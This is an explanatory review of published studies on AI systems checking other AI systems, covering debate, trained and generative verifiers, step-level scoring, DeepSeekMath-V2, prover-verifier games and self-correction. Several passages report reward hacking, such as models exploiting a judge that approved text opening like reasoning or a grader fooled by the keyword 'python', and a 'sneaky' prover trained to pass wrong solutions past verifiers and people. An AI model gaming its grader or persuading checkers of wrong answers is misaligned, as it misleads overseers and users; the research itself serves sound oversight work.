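# AI systems that check other AI systems: what published studies have tested

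## What it means for one AI to check another

Since at least 2018, researchers have run many experiments in which one AI system checks another's work. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text and write answers, computer code or arguments on request. The checker may score a finished answer, write out what is wrong with it, argue against it before a judge, or read other models' answers and revise its own. Each method has worked in some settings and failed in others, and much of the difference comes from how strong the checker is relative to the model it checks.

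The earliest of these experiments tested debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) made two programs compete to convince an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) cite Cobbe and colleagues (2021) for trained verifiers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites Saunders and colleagues (2022) for written self-critique, Du and colleagues (2023) for group discussion, and Bai and colleagues (2022) for reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which trains a model on rewards from another model. Most recently, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model by having it debate itself.

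| Year | Form of checking | Early published test |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Debate before a judge | Irving and colleagues: debaters reveal pixels to a weak image classifier |
| 2021 | Trained answer verifier | Cobbe and colleagues: a small verifier improves a strong model's results |
| 2022 | Written critique | Saunders and colleagues: model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries |
| 2022 | AI feedback as reward | Bai and colleagues: a model's judgements steer the training of a model |
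| 2023 | Multi-agent discussion | Du and colleagues: models exchange answers over several rounds |
| 2026 | Reinforcement learning on debate with recent models | Kenton and colleagues: a weaker, fixed model judges the debates |

Debate training predates the 2026 work in the last row. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained language models as debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), and reported the gain in judge accuracy that a 2023 attempt by Radhakrishnan had failed to show. The 2026 work applied full reinforcement learning to more capable models.

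### The roles

Suppose a model receives a competition mathematics problem and writes a solution that ends in a number. That model is the generator, also called the "proposer" or "prover" in some papers. A verifier reads the problem and the solution, then outputs a score or a verdict on the whole answer or on one step of the reasoning. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) write the yes-or-no case as a function V(x, r), which equals 1 if the verifier accepts response r to problem x and 0 if it rejects it. The verifiers in their experiments are ordinary language models that reason in writing before ending with "Correct" or "Incorrect".

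A critic describes possible errors in an answer. A judge, either a human or a model, decides whether those criticisms are correct and gives the final verdict, often after reading the critique or a debate. One model can fill several of these roles. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model both to write solutions and to criticize them.

Ground truth is the correct label for each answer. Experimenters score the checker, which does not know these labels, by comparing its verdicts with them. The labels usually come from an answer key in mathematics and from running the code against tests in programming. Answer keys can contain mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites a sample of database-query problems in which 62% of the items had annotation errors.

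Researchers need correct answers to measure how well a checker performs, so they test checkers mainly on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. The tasks that most need an AI checker, such as open-ended research or summarizing a very long document, have no answer key. As Kenton and colleagues point out, anyone who had correct labels would train on them directly instead of using an AI judge. Researchers therefore can't tell from these tests whether the results carry over to other work.

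A checker can err by accepting a wrong answer, called a false acceptance, or by rejecting a correct one, called a false rejection. How much harm each error does depends on what the check is for.

### What people use a check for

One use of an AI checker is choosing among candidate answers. Zhou and colleagues drew 64 responses per problem from a generator, had a verifier discard those it judged wrong, and measured the share of correct responses among the rest. The increase over the original share is the verification gain. A false rejection does little harm as long as another correct answer remains, but a false acceptance keeps a wrong answer that could reach the user.

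AI checkers can also supply a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. A common method samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares each one's reward with the group average. The algorithm responds only to the reward, whatever the designers intended. If the model can learn to trigger the grader's errors, training will strengthen whatever triggers them. Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises because the model exploits these errors, while its performance on the task stays the same or gets worse. It is called judge hacking when the exploited grader is the judge of an answer or a debate. Gupta and Joshi describe an extreme case in which an AI judge tended to approve any response that opened like reasoning. After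 training against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

Random errors do much less damage. Suppose the checker falsely accepts wrong answers at rate *a* and falsely rejects correct ones at rate *b*, and each pass earns a reward of 1. A wrong answer then earns *a* on average and a correct one earns 1 − *b*. Training depends on the difference, *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*. With 10% errors in each direction, *J* is 0.8, so training is slower but still favors correct answers. At 50%, *J* is zero, and correct and wrong answers earn the same reward on average.

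Experiments roughly support this. In one that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model of the Qwen family still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model in the same study collapsed at 30%, which the formula does not predict. Egashira and colleagues tested an error that the model could trigger at will. Their grader for arithmetic tasks wrongly accepted answers containing the keyword "python", and accuracy after training was 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound grader. A checker's error rate on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a source of reward, because training changes the answers.

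The check can also go to a person who has to decide whether to believe an answer. The obvious standard is that the person should judge answers more accurately with the check than without it. Recchia and colleagues say the person should also do better than they would by always trusting the model, because someone who knows that a model is usually right can score well by agreeing with it every time without evaluating any answers.

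### Whether checking is easier than producing

All of these uses benefit from a gap between generating and verifying, where recognising a good answer takes less skill or effort than producing one. Sudoku is the standard example. Solving a puzzle means trying many candidate numbers, while checking a finished grid means reading along its rows, columns and boxes. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds that preparation can widen the gap, because an answer key makes a mathematics answer trivial to check and a thorough set of tests does the same for a program. Irving and colleagues make a comparison with P and NP, two classes of problem in computer science. A program can quickly compute the answers to problems in P, and can quickly check the answers to problems in NP once somebody supplies them.

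For many tasks, checking an answer is no easier than producing one. Verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, as Wei notes, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

AI systems can now produce long research reports in minutes, but these reports seem hard to check. Checking one claim can take hours, and one report can contain hundreds. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI-written reports on questions they had posed themselves, in areas where they had published. Among these claims the researchers hid some whose correct labels they already knew, most of them real sentences into which they had planted an error. Working unaided, the specialists labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. AI checkers then disputed existing labels and gave evidence, and the same specialists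 ruled on the disputes. Over four rounds of this, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. So the difficulty of checking depends partly on how the work is presented to the checker.

Whether language models verify answers better than they generate them needs to be tested task by task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that many self-improvement methods are based on the assumption that they do. One study it covers found no such gap on a set of factual questions, and another documents models that generate better than they verify. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's skill at verifying generally rises with its skill at solving the same kind of problem, as one would expect if models often check an answer by working it out again.

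The usual experimental design may push judges to solve the problem themselves. Kenton and colleagues ask the judge whether the final answer is correct, but flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. A judge that has found a flaw must then derive the answer itself, which removes most of the advantage of checking.

### The checker that is weaker than the generator

A checker stronger than the generator is useful mainly for saving money, because it could have done the task itself. Checking is harder when the checker could not have done the task. Most research on debate is motivated by scalable oversight, which means methods that let a weaker supervisor judge a stronger system's work. The supervisor may be a person or an older model, since Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use each generation of AI models to grade the training of the next.

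Irving and colleagues describe three levels of difficulty in supervising a machine. On the easiest tasks, people can show the machine what to do. On harder ones, they cannot do the task themselves but can recognise success, as with a simulated robot's backflip. On the hardest, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the supervisor to notice, so the supervisor needs someone to point it out and then needs to know whether the alleged flaw is real.

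Measurements suggest that AI verifiers miss more errors when the generator, the model whose answers they check, is stronger. Across 15 models, Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers caught far fewer errors as the generator grew stronger, while their acceptance of correct answers rose only slightly. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without access to reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the generator improved.

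*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) covers 19 reward models, which output a score instead of a verdict. The stronger generator's wrong answers passed a fixed cut-off more often, but the effect vanished once the researchers moved the cut-off so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed. This suggests that some of the decline comes from using a cut-off that doesn't suit the generator. However, resetting the cut-off this way requires knowing which answers are correct, which a weak supervisor doesn't know.

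### How to score a checker

The natural way to score a checker is by accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, but accuracy is misleading whenever correct and wrong answers are unequal in number. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a checker passes 90% of the correct answers (180) and 10% of the wrong ones (80). It also rejects 720 wrong answers, so 900 of its verdicts are right and its accuracy is 90%. But someone who sees only the 260 answers it passed is looking at a set in which 180, or 69%, are correct and nearly a third are wrong.

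The share of passed answers that are correct depends on the generator as much as on the checker. If the checker's pass rates for correct and wrong answers stayed the same, 90% of the passed answers would be correct with a generator that was right half the time, but only 32% with one that was right 5% of the time. A checker that looks dependable on easy problems can therefore pass mostly wrong answers on hard ones, even if its pass rates haven't changed.

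Accuracy is also flawed because a checker that rejected all 1,000 answers without reading them would still score 80%. Two other measures address this problem, and both appear repeatedly in the literature on debate.

Macro-F1 scores the checker separately on correct and wrong answers, then takes the plain mean of the two scores, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one. The score for correct answers is the harmonic mean of the share of passed answers that are correct and the share of correct answers that passed, which is low if either share is low. The score for wrong answers is calculated the same way, using rejected answers instead of passed ones. The checker in the example gets 0.86, and the one that rejects everything gets 0.44. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because accuracy would have rewarded judges that default to a single verdict.

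The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the checker's verdicts and the truth. It uses four counts: correct answers passed, correct answers rejected, wrong answers passed and wrong answers rejected. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The example checker scores 0.73, and a checker that rejects everything scores 0 by convention. Kenton and colleagues track the coefficient during training and treat a steady fall as the sign of reward hacking, since it drops whether the judge becomes too lenient or too harsh.

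Neither measure shows whether a checker is more prone to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, so studies need to report both error rates as well. On one mathematics test in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based program that compared final answers accepted no wrong ones and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a strong bias towards acceptance in models that check their own answers to questions about medical images, with the odds of a mistaken verdict 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For training, Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptance the worse error because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward.

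Even the newest models can be too strict as checkers rather than too lenient. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 of them, including GPT-6 Astra, by having them write programs to check the work of AI agents. Every model was worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting bad ones, and the share of valid solutions accepted ranged from 21% to 70%. On one class of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs rejected every attempt to cheat the check but accepted only 23% of the valid solutions.

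## Verifier models that score answers and reasoning steps

A common way to use a verifier is to have the generator attempt the same problem many times and keep the attempt the verifier scores highest. Researchers call this best-of-*n* selection, where *n* is the number of attempts. A language model generates each word partly at random, so its attempts differ, and a model that usually gets a problem wrong may still sometimes get it right.

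Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built such a system for GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. Their method went as follows:

1. They trained an existing language model further on written solutions to 7,500 of the problems. This model became the generator. They stopped after two passes through the data because longer training made its solutions too similar to one another.
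2. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the answer key.
3. They trained a second model, the verifier, to read a problem and a solution and predict the label. Its output is a probability that the solution is correct.
4. On each new problem, they sampled 100 solutions, scored them all and returned the one with the highest score.

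A 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a single answer from a 175-billion-parameter model trained on the same problems. Adding the verifier therefore improved results about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. The verifier did not help when the training set was small, probably because it memorised the right answers to the training problems before it learned anything general about correct reasoning.

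Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. This is encouraging for using weak models to check strong ones, but the researchers suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse signs of a good solution instead of checking the work thoroughly.

In this study, sampling more solutions improved performance up to about 400 per problem, after which performance declined. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier badly overrates, and choosing the highest-scoring solution then selects it. Nobody had trained the generator to fool the verifier, but searching through enough of its ordinary attempts had a similar effect.

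### The arithmetic of selection

The checker from the background section shows why more attempts stop helping. It passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the generator is right 20% of the time. The probability that at least one of ten samples is correct is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

Suppose the user takes the first sample that passes. Each sample passes with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so at least one of the ten passes with probability 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or 95%. Of the samples that pass, 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%, are correct. The user therefore gets a correct answer 66% of the time (0.95 × 0.69). Drawing more samples would bring the 95% closer to 100% but wouldn't change the 69%.

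| Samples | At least one is correct | First passed sample is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 3 | 49% | 41% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 69% |

These figures assume that every sample has the same 20% chance of being correct, independently of the others, and that the checker's errors are independent too. Real problems vary in difficulty. If the generator solved half the problems 40% of the time and the other half never, its average would still be 20%, but ten samples would contain a correct answer on only 50% of the problems, and the first sample the checker passed would be correct on 43%. Extra samples also don't help if the generator keeps misreading a question in the same way and the checker accepts the misreading.

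A verifier that outputs a score can get past the 69% ceiling because the user can set a stricter cut-off. If the cut-off passed half of the correct answers and 1% of the wrong ones, 93% of passed answers would be correct, though it would take more samples to find one that passed. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from many samples works like a very strict cut-off. It helps as long as the highest scores go mostly to correct answers, and the decline after 400 samples suggests that this eventually stops being true.

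### Scoring the answer or scoring each step

Labelling solutions by their final answers teaches a verifier to accept some flawed reasoning, because a solution that reaches the right answer by a guess, or through two errors that cancel out, is still labelled correct. Verifiers trained on these labels are called outcome verifiers. For a process verifier, each step has its own label, usually from a person who has read the reasoning. Many papers call the two types outcome-supervised reward models (ORMs) and process-supervised reward models (PRMs).

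*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used GSM8K to compare verifiers trained with each kind of feedback. Annotators read 1,560 model-written solutions and marked the first major mistake in each, which gave a correct or incorrect label for every step. The researchers then sampled 96 solutions per test problem and used each verifier's scores to help choose among them. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often the solution still contained an incorrect step.

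| Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a bad step |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both verifiers did much better than taking the most common answer, but the difference between them is too small to mean much. The figures for bad steps come from 200 problems per method, and the outcome verifier's 4.4% could be from 0.6% to 8.3% depending on how one treats disagreements between annotators. Uesato and colleagues also found that the outcome verifier's predictions agreed more closely with people's labels on the steps than with the final-answer labels in its own training data. This may be because, on simple arithmetic, recognising sound steps is the easiest way to predict whether the answer will be right.

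Final answers were less adequate as the generator's only training signal. One generator was given five worked examples in its prompt and otherwise trained only on final answers. Even when an outcome verifier chose among its attempts, 12.4% of its solutions with correct final answers contained an incorrect step.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) strengthened the case for process verifiers by using harder problems and far more labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, they collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. They mostly showed labellers solutions that their current verifier rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the verifier had to be wrong about at least one step in each. Labellers stopped at the first incorrect step.

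The process verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82, but if one of those steps were at 10%, the score would fall to 0.08. The process verifier chose from up to 1,860 solutions per problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The outcome verifier did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and the process verifier's lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the models could not have seen in training, the process verifier chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time and the outcome verifier 63.8%, while the most common answer was right 61.3% of the time.

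That comparison was not entirely fair, because the two verifiers had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, using the large process verifier instead of human labellers. They trained small verifiers on identical solutions and changed only the labels. Verifiers trained on step labels performed best at every amount of data. Those trained on whole-solution labels from the large verifier came second, and those trained on labels from the answer key came last, because the key marks a solution correct even when flawed reasoning happens to reach the right answer.

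The researchers think the amount of data explains why Uesato and colleagues had found so little difference between step labels and outcome labels. In their own results, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels worked better once there were many of them. Step labels also show where a solution went wrong. Nearly every attempt at a hard problem contains an error somewhere, so marking only the whole solution as wrong gives the verifier little information.

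Hundreds of thousands of human labels are expensive, so later projects produced step labels automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual method. A model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the share of completions that reach the right answer becomes that step's label. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) used a version of this method to produce 1.5 million step labels from about 12,000 problems. But the label measures how often the model reaches the answer from that point, not whether the step is correct, because a strong model may recover from a wrong step and a weak one may fail after a correct step. The method also needs an answer key, so it can't label tasks without known answers, where people most need a verifier.

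### Verifiers that reason before they score

The verifiers described so far produce numbers without any explanation. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models to write out a check of the solution and then answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes".

In one example problem, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for buying both. A solution that ignored the word "each" priced the pair at $8, and a conventional verifier gave it a score of 0.999. The generative verifier, which writes out its check, recomputed the price as $16, marked the step incorrect and gave the solution a score of 0.0015.

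The model Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the training examples for these checks. When it was asked only to check a solution, it often gave a poor explanation and reached the right verdict by luck. The researchers therefore gave it a reference solution to use while writing, and kept only the checks whose verdicts matched the true label. The trained verifier received no reference solutions.

Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of GSM8K problems in one attempt and 93.4% when a much smaller generative verifier chose among its solutions. A conventional verifier choosing from the same solutions scored only a few points lower, so most of that gain comes from having any decent verifier. After training only on grade-school problems, the generative verifier reached 56.1% on college mathematics, compared with 53.0% for the conventional one, and 91.1% on elementary mathematics, compared with 90.6%. On MATH, it needed 6.4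 times fewer solutions to match the conventional verifier's best result. A version that answered "Yes" or "No" without writing out its reasoning did about as well as the conventional verifier or slightly better, so the generative verifier's advantage comes mainly from the written reasoning.

Written checks can also vary between runs, so it is worth repeating them. Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of 32 checks per solution. If the checker's errors were independent between runs, requiring an answer to pass two checks in the earlier example would let through 81% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, and the ceiling would rise from 69% to 95%. In practice, the runs come from one model and repeat some of the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller.

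Training still mattered more than size at this point. Gemini 1.0 Pro, when only prompted to act as a verifier, did worse than the smaller trained models, even with the same number of repeated checks.

### Grading proofs: DeepSeekMath-V2

A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so neither outcome labels nor automatic step labels are available. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to work on proofs, starting with the verifier.

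The researchers collected 17,503 problems from mathematics competitions, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier reads a proof, lists the problems it finds and assigns one of these grades. Reinforcement learning trains it to match the experts' grades. If its output follows the required format, the reward is 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s* is the expert's grade and *s′* is the verifier's.

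Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a flawed proof a grade of 0 gets full marks even if the errors it lists don't exist. Such a list wouldn't help anyone repair the proof. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's written analyses, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed errors are real and justify the grade. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that inventing errors would lower the reward.

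The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier supplied those ratings, and the verifier was trained to earn high ratings from it. Some of the increase could therefore reflect features that the meta-verifier rates highly instead of better analyses.

The next job was to train the proof generator. The researchers had noticed that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to declare the proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They made self-assessment part of the reward. The generator writes a proof and then grades it by the verifier's rules, and its reward is

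*R* = 0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-grade) × (quality of the self-analysis).

The verifier grades the proof. The accuracy of the self-grade is again one minus its difference from the verifier's grade, and meta-verification provides the quality rating. A correct proof with an accurate, well-argued self-assessment receives a reward of 1. A worthless proof receives 0.24 if the generator grades it 0 and explains why, and nothing if the generator grades it as perfect. For a proof that deserves 0.5, the reward is up to 0.62 if the self-assessment identifies the gaps and at most 0.50 if it rates the proof as perfect. The generator therefore receives a higher reward for reporting errors than for hiding them, and a higher one still for fixing them before it answers.

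As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers automated the grading of these examples too. They ran many independent verifications of each new proof, then had the meta-verifier examine every analysis that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to human experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders completely, and the researchers say that its grades agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

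For the hardest problems, the final model served as both generator and verifier. It wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs in light of the criticisms. It repeated this up to 16 times, or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results:

| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved, a gold-medal score |
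| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved and partial credit on a fifth, a gold-medal score |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

The human grading makes these the most convincing results in the paper. The DeepSeek verifier graded some of the other experiments, including a comparison in which DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so those results depend on the verifier being right. Every fully solved competition problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. That suggests the verifier was reliable here, but 24 competition problems are too few to estimate how often a wrong proof would pass all 64 checks.

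### Training a model to be checkable

Retraining the verifier also protects against reward hacking, which *VeriGate* (2026) warns can happen with step scores too. Anil and colleagues proposed prover-verifier games in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). In these games, the generator, called the prover, has to convince a weaker verifier, and training deliberately searches for the verifier's errors.

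Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied a version of the game to language models. They used the word legibility for reasoning that is clear and easy to check, and worried that training a model only to give correct answers makes its reasoning less legible. Their method trains three kinds of model in repeated rounds:

- A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
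- A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

When the sneaky prover fools the verifier, it exposes weaknesses that the next round of training can correct. Empty persuasion then works less well for the helpful prover, so training more strongly favors solutions whose correctness the verifier can judge.

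Over the course of training, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time to check solutions also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, even though the provers were trained with a small model and not with people. The small verifier seems to be a reasonable substitute for a human reader who has little time.

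The method also produces a model that is better at misleading people, who became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. A developer would release only the helpful prover, but Kirchner and colleagues needed to know which solutions were correct to separate the two roles. On a task without an answer key, a developer might reward a persuasive wrong solution as a helpful one.

Training for legibility can also reduce accuracy. A helpful prover receives less reward for a correct solution that the small verifier can't check, so training steers it away from difficult methods, even when they would have solved the problem. This loss should grow with the gap between the prover's ability and the verifier's, which makes it a particular concern for very capable models.

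The name "prover" comes from interactive proofs in computer science, where a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and has a mathematical guarantee against accepting false claims. Trained verifiers have no such guarantee. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that researchers measure these verifiers by their average performance, which can hide errors that a prover could exploit every time. A guarantee requires a check with a known chance of catching a false claim, whatever the prover does, and few tasks have one. An example of such a check is testing a conference schedule against one of its 20 requirements, chosen at random. If the schedule breaks any of them, the check catches the problem at least 5% of the time, and repeating it raises that chance.

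The same researchers also had one language model question another about very hard science and general-knowledge questions. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

### Finding the mistake

Best-of-*n* results show whether a verifier can rank solutions, but a verifier can rank well without being able to identify the errors in the ones it ranks low. A more direct test of that ability is to give the verifier a solution and ask it to locate the first mistake.

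*ProcessBench* (2024) contains 3,400 solutions to math problems in which people have marked the first wrong step, if any. The verifier has to identify that step or label the whole solution correct. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A verifier that labeled every solution correct would score 0, and one that was right on 90% of the correct solutions and 40% of the flawed ones would score 55%.

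While building the test, the researchers found that a correct answer to a hard problem is poor evidence of correct reasoning. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH, and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets. An outcome verifier trained on hard problems therefore learns from many flawed solutions that are labeled correct.

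A review, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), reports that in the first tests most process verifiers did poorly on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and often did worse than general-purpose models told to criticise each step. The exception was a verifier trained on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. Those models date from 2024, but good labels still seem to matter. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tested several process verifiers on ProcessBench. The best overall was trained on a large collection of step labels, while one trained on machine-guessed labels scored very low.

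Later tests used harder mathematics and changed what counts as an error. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses open-ended problems at the limit of what models can solve, and the verifier must judge every step. A step counts as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake, even if its own logic is fine. If step 3 of a ten-step proof is wrong and every later step depends on it, a verifier only has to identify step 3 on ProcessBench but must reject steps 3 through 10 on Hard2Verify, so scores on the two benchmarks aren't comparable.

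*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses both tests and distinguishes false acceptance and false rejection from a third kind of error, in which the verifier correctly detects that a solution is flawed but identifies the wrong step as the mistake. This error matters a lot to someone who wants to fix flawed solutions or train a generator on the step scores, but not to someone who only wants to discard bad solutions.

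A choice between correct and incorrect may be too crude for research-level proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) has a model split a proof into the smallest possible deductions and mark each as verified, flawed or open. A step counts as flawed only if the model can show a specific error, and stays open if the model can neither confirm nor refute it. The instructions also forbid the model to verify a step by substituting its own argument. This addresses a weakness described in the background section, where a judge solves the problem itself instead of checking the work it was given.

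Process verifiers are still uncommon outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that most research deals with formal reasoning, where logic alone settles whether a step is correct. It trains a verifier for systems that look up documents as they reason, where each step must also agree with the retrieved passages. *BioPRM* (2026) does something similar for biology laboratory instructions, with a judgement on each step, an error type and a separate verdict on the whole procedure. Neither task has a simple answer key, so both verifiers depend on how well correct steps are defined and labelled.

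Even perfect checking of individual steps would miss some bad solutions. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied correct answers that models reach by a shortcut, such as guessing a formula and confirming that it fits. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size from the sixth root and tried nearby numbers until the product matched. Every step was valid, but the model skipped the number theory that the problem was meant to test. The shortcut doesn't matter to someone who only needs the primes, but it makes the score a less reliable measure of mathematical ability.

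The researchers built an AI judge to detect such shortcuts and compared its results with specialists' labels for 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The judge found 61% of the shortcuts the specialists identified, including 76% in mathematics and 44% in chemistry. Ren and colleagues therefore describe their estimates of how common shortcuts are as lower bounds. But their figures also imply that the specialists considered about a third of the solutions the judge flagged legitimate. The missed shortcuts and false flags nearly cancelled out, so the judge flagged 32.4% of solutions, close to the specialists' 35.2%, even though it was often wrong about which solutions contained shortcuts.

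## Models that criticise and revise their own work

The verifiers in the previous section mostly choose among finished answers. In self-correction, a model instead tries to improve a single answer by criticising it and writing a new version, and it can repeat these steps several times. This needs no second model, but the critic has the same gaps in its knowledge as the generator.

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) tested this loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They gave the model separate prompts for answering, criticising and revising, and asked for criticism that pointed to a specific passage and proposed a concrete change. Each revision prompt included the earlier drafts and criticisms, and the loop ran at most four times. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to *N* one at a time, criticised it as slow, and replaced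 the loop with the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2.

Revision helped most on tasks judged by preference. GPT-4's revised dialogue replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first drafts. On grade-school mathematics, revision raised GPT-4's score from 92.9% to 93.1% and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. The models failed to detect their own mistakes, and ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated that an answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics rose to more than five percentage points.

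### Three kinds of feedback

Papers on self-correction often mix three set-ups that give very different results:

- **No outside information.** The model has only the problem and its own answer. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction.
- **Outside feedback.** The model also sees something it could obtain in ordinary use, such as test results for a program or pages from a web search.
- **Leaked labels.** The experimenters look up the correct answer and use it to guide the loop, which nobody could do on a problem whose answer they didn't already know.

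The third set-up can be hard to spot because the model may never see the label. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) first followed earlier studies and used the label only to end the loop as soon as the answer was correct. They then repeated the experiment without labels, so the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

| Model and test | First answer | Labels decide when to stop | No labels, two rounds |
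|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Because revision stops once the answer is correct, it can never replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so accuracy cannot fall. Even random guessing would produce a large gain on the common-sense questions, which have five options each. A model that started at 75.8% and guessed twice among the four remaining options whenever it was wrong would correct half its errors and end at 87.9%, close to GPT-3.5's 89.7%.

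Without labels, accuracy did not improve for any of the four models tested, and trying three different criticism prompts did not change this result. The size of the loss is less certain, because GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test in the table. Its fall from 95.5% to 89.0% amounts to 13 questions.

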